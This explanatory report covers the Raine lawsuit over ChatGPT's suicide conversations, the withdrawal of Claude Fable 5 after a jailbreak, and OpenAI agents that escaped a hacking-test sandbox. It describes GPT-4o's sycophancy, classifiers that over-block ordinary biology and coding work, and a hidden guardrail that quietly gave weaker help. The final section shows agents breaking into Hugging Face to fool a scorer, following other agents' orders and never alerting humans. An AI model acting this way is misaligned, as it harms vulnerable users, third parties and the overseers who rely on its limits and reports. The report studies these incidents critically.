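TIME quotes the 2022 and 2024 wording of the guidelines, so there is little doubt that the text changed. OpenAI's motive is only alleged. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told the magazine that OpenAI made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement", and that the 2024 rules contradicted each other. The rules aren't strictly contradictory, since a crisis counsellor keeps people talking without encouraging self-harm, but a counsellor has training and judgement that a chatbot may lack.

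The dates support the family's account less clearly than the complaint suggests. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If so, ChatGPT began moving away from flat refusals more than a year before the May 2024 guidelines.

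The effect of the February revision is also hard to isolate. The family says that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. But they also allege that ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January, before the revision. A deepening crisis could have increased his use of the chatbot under either set of rules. And since training lags behind changes to the rules, the new wording may not have had much effect at first.

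OpenAI was also still training its models not to give self-harm instructions. If the family's quotations are accurate and fairly chosen, ChatGPT's responses violated rules still in force, so the loosening can't fully explain them.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the cases

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said the family had quoted selectively from the chats and that its response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It gave the court the transcripts under seal. According to TechSpot, the filing cites Adam's statement to ChatGPT that a medication had worsened his depression. Edelson called the response disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

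OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail in long conversations, and that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is and let through content they should block. Both statements concern ChatGPT as a whole, not Adam's conversations.

More suits soon followed. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 of them together under one judge in February 2026, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes some claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and others that it endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's death.

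By 1 December 2026 the San Francisco group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas people harmed by a service generally have to prove carelessness. OpenAI may also argue that free speech law protects a chatbot's words, but the judge in an earlier case against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, rejected that defence and let most of the claims proceed.

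The reported rulings against OpenAI have concerned procedure and have not decided whether ChatGPT caused a death. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August the San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

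### A chatbot trained on approval

About two weeks after Adam Raine died, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously sycophantic. The company withdrew it within days and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and this signal can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

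The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is unpleasant for most users and dangerous for someone in despair, who may need a listener to disagree. The Raines allege that when Adam wrote that life was meaningless, an earlier version of GPT-4o responded in a similar way, telling him that the mindset "makes sense in its own dark way".

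OpenAI's checks did not catch the update's sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Two days after completing the release, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

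The written rules discouraged sycophancy throughout, so looser rules did not cause it. GPT-4o acquired the tendency from its training, as the intrinsic explanation predicts. But OpenAI also says it accidentally weakened a restraint on that tendency, which gives the removal explanation some support.

Adam never used the April update, but it is relevant to his case because it shows how GPT-4o's training could push the model towards agreement. The version he used may have had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April, and The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer later called the model "insufficiently aligned". These remarks make the family's claim more plausible, but they don't show how sycophantic the earlier version was.

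### Guardrails that weaken as a conversation grows

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI also described how ChatGPT's safeguards can fail without any change to the rules or the model. The safeguards work best in short exchanges, and in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

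The model keeps its training throughout a conversation because its weights don't change, but each reply also depends on the earlier text. After hundreds of intimate messages, that text may influence its replies more than the habits it learned mostly from short examples.

If this happened to Adam, the transcripts should show ChatGPT's replies starting out safe in each conversation and getting worse later on. If the main cause was sycophancy or the looser rules, bad replies should also appear early. The number of chats per day isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because 300 short conversations would weaken the guardrails much less than one very long one.

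The looser rules may have made this weakness more dangerous. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide is less likely to have a long conversation about it than one instructed to keep talking. OpenAI kept the ban on encouraging self-harm, but it may have made ChatGPT more likely to have long conversations about suicide, where its guardrails worked less well than in short exchanges.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long test conversations it had chosen because models were likely to fail them. In 2026, it began giving ChatGPT short summaries of safety concerns from earlier conversations. OpenAI says the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in its tests on suicide and self-harm.

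### More than a million people a week

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had claimed more than 700 million weekly users that August, so the estimate implies over a million people a week.

OpenAI produced its estimates by writing detailed definitions of the warning signs, reviewing them with outside mental health experts, and looking for the signs in real conversations. Conversations with these signs are rare, so small errors matter a great deal. If one user in a thousand were planning suicide, and a detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else, about half of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real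 cases, and that its estimates may change considerably.

OpenAI also retrained GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that, after the retraining, replies about suicide and self-harm in real use fell short of its standards 65% less often. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, 91% of the new model's replies met the standards, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer bad ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another about the replies only 71% to 77% of the time.

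These results suggest that ChatGPT's replies improved, but they don't measure how many people it harmed or helped. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan may have made it before opening the program. OpenAI gave the percentage fall in substandard replies in real use but not the starting rate, so readers can't calculate how many people received one. Knowing whether a reply met the standard also isn't enough to know whether it harmed or helped the person who received it.

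To measure the effect, researchers would have to find out what happened to users afterwards and compare them with similar people who had used a different version or no chatbot. The lawsuits describe individual lives in detail, but they can't provide this comparison because they come from people who believe ChatGPT did harm, and someone it persuaded to call a hotline has no reason to sue.

### Hearings, new laws and more lawsuits

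Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, alongside other parents who blamed chatbots for harm to their children. The following month California's governor signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and defines them broadly enough to cover some general assistants as well as products sold as friends or partners. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law also lets people sue over violations that injure them. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

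These laws require certain guardrails, so they also apply to a company that never built any. They do less to address sycophancy or guardrails that fail in use. A reminder to take a break may shorten a conversation, but it doesn't improve the model's behavior if the user continues.

The Raines had asked for stronger measures, including mandatory age checks and automatically ending any conversation about self-harm methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In October, OpenAI (2025) said it was building a system to predict whether a user is under 18. TechSpot reports that the company also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with minors, which returns them to a rule close to the one from 2022. For adults, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that notifies a user's chosen contact when the user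 may need support.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states used the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, so their complaints are closer to one argument than to eight independent ones. The states cite both ChatGPT's sycophancy and the break-in at Hugging Face, presenting a chatbot that flatters teenagers and an agent that hacks a company as parts of the same danger.

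### How far the evidence supports each cause

OpenAI loosened its written rules, but there is little evidence that this led to Adam Raine's death. ChatGPT's supportive style apparently came before the 2024 guidelines, and the alleged discussion of methods began before the 2025 revision. Fortune (2025) reported a study by the research organisation RAND which found that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all needed "further refinement" in how they answered questions about suicide. A change to OpenAI's rules can't explain the weaknesses in Gemini and Claude.

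The evidence is better for the two faults in the system, sycophancy and safeguards that weaken over long conversations, because OpenAI has acknowledged both and tried to fix them. The replies the family quotes are consistent with sycophancy, though the family chose which replies to quote. Weakened safeguards are just as plausible an explanation, but testing it requires the full transcripts.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI reported its improvements. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him to see death as freedom. If a court accepts that account, it will be harder to blame the rule changes of 2024 and 2025 alone, because OpenAI had by then retrained the model and added protections for minors.

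OpenAI could also test the removal explanation by training one copy of GPT-4o on the 2022 guidelines and another on the 2025 guidelines, giving both the messages that Adam sent, and comparing their replies. The experiment would be imperfect because Adam would have responded differently to a different chatbot, but it would still show whether the old rule would have stopped the replies that his parents blame for his death.

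## Claude Fable 5, withdrawn for fear its guardrails could be bypassed

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw the model worldwide for almost three weeks. The families suing OpenAI went to court after deaths, but the government acted before anyone had publicly reported harm from Fable 5. Officials had learned that researchers could bypass the model's guardrails, though nobody had removed them, and feared what an attacker might do with the model by bypassing them too.

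### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to 12 American companies so that they could repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had guardrails that reliably prevented misuse. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing guardrails sufficient.

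That public version was Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a version for selected cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains in a footnote that the safeguards "are what distinguish the two models", and the system card calls them "two configurations" of one model. By Anthropic's account, the guardrails are therefore the main difference between the versions, and the reason each is available to different users.

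Anthropic said that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where Fable 5's classifiers never passed a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. When the company gave Fable 5 hacking tasks and set the classifiers to block answers outright, the model made no progress, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests.

Bypassing Fable 5's guardrails was potentially much more serious than bypassing an older model's, because someone who got past all the relevant ones would reach the hacking ability that Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5's users. A bypass of Opus 4.8 would give them only Opus 4.8's hacking ability.

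Anthropic lifted Mythos 5's guardrails only in certain areas. The company found little misaligned behaviour in the underlying model, about as much as in Opus 4.8. The dispute was almost entirely about what people might do with the model's abilities, rather than how the model itself tended to behave.

### From release to withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week, found a way past some of its guardrails and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. *How Amazon and the White House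 ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

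The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told them the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

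### The administration's account

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said the jailbreak defeated the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks added that Anthropic could hardly call a bypass minor when it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

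In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness." Other sources told Fox Business the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the security news site teiss, a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

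Both sides agree that Anthropic kept the models online after officials asked it to take them down. The charge that it refused to fix them is weaker, because nobody could have built and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. Another source complained, more fairly, that Anthropic should at least have paused access while it investigated. A critic in Lawfare similarly argued that the company was wrong to dismiss the government's concerns.

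The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A better classifier would not have met that condition. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

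At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. Amazon's report may therefore have determined when the government took a step that some officials already wanted.

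### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that officials had treated a narrow jailbreak as if it were a universal one. A universal jailbreak lets someone use a model as though it had no guardrails. A narrow one works only for a particular kind of request, so an attacker would need other jailbreaks to carry out a whole operation.

The company divided narrow jailbreaks further because it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak can get a request in this margin past the classifiers without producing anything dangerous.

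| Kind of jailbreak | What gets through | Anthropic's view of Fable 5 on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution | All the jailbreaks reported so far |
| Narrow and harmful | A specific kind of harmful help | None reported |
| Universal | A wide range of harmful help | None found |

Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But Britain's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before the release, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

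Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

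If Haiku 4.5 could do it, the demonstration is not evidence that anyone had reached Mythos-level abilities. The same method might still have worked on harder targets. Anthropic says the method exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a great deal to lose from a different answer.

Some outsiders supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at the company's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Moussouris thought the model had given defenders the kind of help it was meant to give. More than 100 experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. They also argued that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding flaws, which is hard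 to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits them better than any other model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* warned that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, halt nearly all new releases. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) agrees that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a government can reasonably tolerate fewer gaps in a more dangerous model's guardrails. It would still need to know what the jailbreak produced, and the public evidence points to routine defensive work.

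### No reported harm

On 12 June Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result. Officials told reporters and Congress what attackers or foreign powers might do with the models, but named no attack or victim. They inferred the danger from the model's abilities and the weakness they saw in its guardrails.

The lack of reported harm is only weak evidence that Fable 5 was safe, because the public had used it for only three days. Waiting for an attack on a bank would also have defeated the purpose of the controls. But withdrawing the models hurt security teams, who lost tools they were using to find and repair flaws.

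### Complaints that Fable 5 blocked too much

Many customers were complaining that Fable 5's guardrails blocked too much at the time Amazon's researchers were finding that the guardrails let something through. The classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results could trigger them.

These customers usually got an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch rather than a refusal. They were arguably still better off than if Anthropic had withheld Fable 5 and left them with Opus 4.8 for everything. A biologist would see little of that benefit, though, if their work triggered the classifiers all day. Anthropic reported that less than 5% of sessions involved a switch, but that figure is an average across all users and doesn't separate mistaken switches from justified ones.

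Another guardrail caused more anger because Anthropic had hidden it. When Fable 5 detected a request to help develop advanced language models, it could give less effective help without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, called this "appalling". By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026), but it kept them in place.

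The complaints about hacking and biology requests have much the same cause as the jailbreak problem. A classifier strict enough to stop nearly every attacker will also stop many defenders, and a looser one lets more of both through. Frustrated customers can also turn to the growing market for models that do not refuse, which Anthropic's classifiers do not cover.

Anthropic's fix made this trade-off worse for programmers. With the government's help, the company trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The trade-off improved for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related switches to the older model by about 85% in the company's tests.

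### What Anthropic agreed to

Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails, returned first. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved American organisations to use it, citing "significant progress" in the talks. The government could approve Mythos 5's users by name, which was impossible for a public product. But access controls can fail too. Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorised people reached the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach.

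The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic's own list was more specific. It promised to:

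- give officials early access to major new models and their guardrails, so that they could test both before release;
- tell the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and share the repairs for testing;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

During the dispute, the press reported that officials were demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass, but neither list includes such a requirement. Anthropic also said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had examined both the old and the new guardrails and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government testers had a high opinion of the same guardrails whose weakness had prompted the order.

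To avoid another such argument, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work.

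The government did not commit to that scale. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, and the law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and no appeal process. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share their models voluntarily. By the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI had already limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

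## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face with guardrails off

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of what attackers might do with it. Ten days after the model returned, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had turned off some of their guardrails for the test.

Several experts said that OpenAI's own decisions explained the break-in and that talk of "rogue" AI distracted from those decisions. But OpenAI had asked the models to attack only the programs in the test. The dispute is over whether the missing guardrails can also explain why the models attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

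### A test with some impossible tasks

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions published in May 2026. Each task gives a model a known flaw in a real program to turn into a working attack. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The best performer in the researchers' own trials, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 157 tasks, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

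For the test, OpenAI made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and ran them without the classifiers that guard its public products. The models worked in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent and to work with other agents, meaning copies of a model that each work on a task over many steps using software tools. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

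ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to attack through the assigned flaw, which would leave a model no honest way to succeed on those tasks. OpenAI counted 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

### From the first warnings to the disclosure

The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used. Signs of trouble had appeared in May, while OpenAI was still training the research model. Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

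| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared system asking other agents for a missing file; others soon do the same |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
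| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the shared system; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the message board |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
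| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it then connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish separate reports |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The company connected its agents to the break-in four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

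The best figures on the scale of the incident come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

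The agents divided up the work, with one handing out hundreds of assignments. They vetoed some of one another's plans, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing some messages cryptographically. At other times they overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to stop.

In about two days, the models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and obtained credentials for other parts of its network. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Agents also attacked OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

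### What the agents were looking for

In July, OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. The August reports describe a stranger motive. Within hours of setting up the new message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the hacking. But some had read the ExploitGym paper online and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the assigned flaw, so they expected to fail if they submitted a correct flag they hadn't obtained honestly.

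Many of the agents therefore went into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked, so they could try to fool it. METR had an AI program classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. The program classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most agents gave several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

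The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks for the answers they already had, without breaking into Hugging Face.

### What the outside investigators could check

Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI limited the period they could study to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

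OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report before publication. METR says it marked every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for a person to read in the time available, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had.

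Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with a great deal at stake chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The counts are probably still about right, because METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in those days. METR's account of the agents' motives is less reliable because it depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading.

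### The case against OpenAI

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thought that describing the agent as acting on its own let OpenAI escape part of the blame. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The National (2026) reported a similar complaint from Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, that the press was discussing "rogue" models and not what OpenAI had done. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that people had relaxed the controls and underestimated how well the model would find an unexpected way to succeed.

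Others went further and said the model had obeyed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it "was doing what it was asked". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that "It was asked to do something, and it did it." OpenAI had indeed set its models a hacking test. But Woodward also said the model had cheated, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it did what it was asked.

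The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the fullest version of this argument. A language model only produces text, Newport writes, and a separate control program turns that text into actions. The model came up with an odd but rational plan, as language models often do, and the control program carried it out. Such systems are built to get around network restrictions and break into servers, and the ExploitGym paper had already reported that models often used a different flaw from the one assigned. Newport therefore blames "OpenAI's sloppiness" rather than a rogue agent. He cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had adopted aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, and had been warned that a "breakaway hacking incident" could follow.

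There is good evidence that OpenAI was careless. Its own timeline shows that staff traced an alert to the right test two weeks before the break-in. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised to learn from another OpenAI post that the company had only just started monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that such tests were normal but that OpenAI should probably have cut this one off completely from the outside world.

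Cools and Gebru could be wrong that the models did as they were told and still be right that OpenAI was responsible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks that breaking into an outside firm was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods, but he also holds OpenAI responsible: "You have to be able to contain it."

### Did the models do as they were told?

Under ExploitGym's published instructions, an attack on the named server counts only if it relies on the given flaw. OpenAI has not released the exact wording it used, but METR reports that the instructions made the restriction clear and warned agents that they would fail if they used another approach.

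The agents' reasoning is further evidence that they knew the attack was not permitted. Models like these write out their thinking as they work, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and in many transcripts the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another noted that the attack lay outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Written reasoning does not always reflect why a model acts, but an agent that had mistaken Hugging Face for a permitted target would have had little reason to write this.

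Some agents held back. One called the others' attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human in their reasoning, and none did.

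This means the models were not obeying instructions in any ordinary sense. Newport is right that models often ignore the assigned flaw, but that suggests the tendency is common and does not show that it is harmless. Exploiting a different flaw in the assigned program breaks a rule of the test, whereas attacking Hugging Face harmed a company that had never agreed to take part.

A more careful defence is that the models broke the limits but kept to the goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the future of AI, told Nolan in July that the model followed its goal in an unexpected way but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". That fits most of the evidence and rules out the models having developed a hostile aim of their own. But some of the behaviour described in the August reports fits it less well. Some agents ran experiments because the findings might help the others,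 even though doing so would probably ruin their own results, and one reasoned that it had drifted from its original task into work for the "swarm".

Those agents were, in a sense, following instructions from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. A second agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. METR notes that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed instructions from unfamiliar agents. Stamos and Woodward were therefore partly right about obedience, but by this stage the instructions were not coming from OpenAI.

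### How training rewarded cheating

The break-in looks like an unusually elaborate case of reward hacking. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and when they could not earn one, they tried to deceive whatever would award it. OpenAI was slow to describe it this way. Its July statement, published under the label "Security", was mostly about the flaws the models had found. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and only briefly mentioned a need for better alignment. In August, OpenAI listed four kinds of misalignment behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

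OpenAI reached this view after examining how it had trained the research model. Training rewards a model for good results, so a model that cheats without getting caught learns to cheat more. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the research model.

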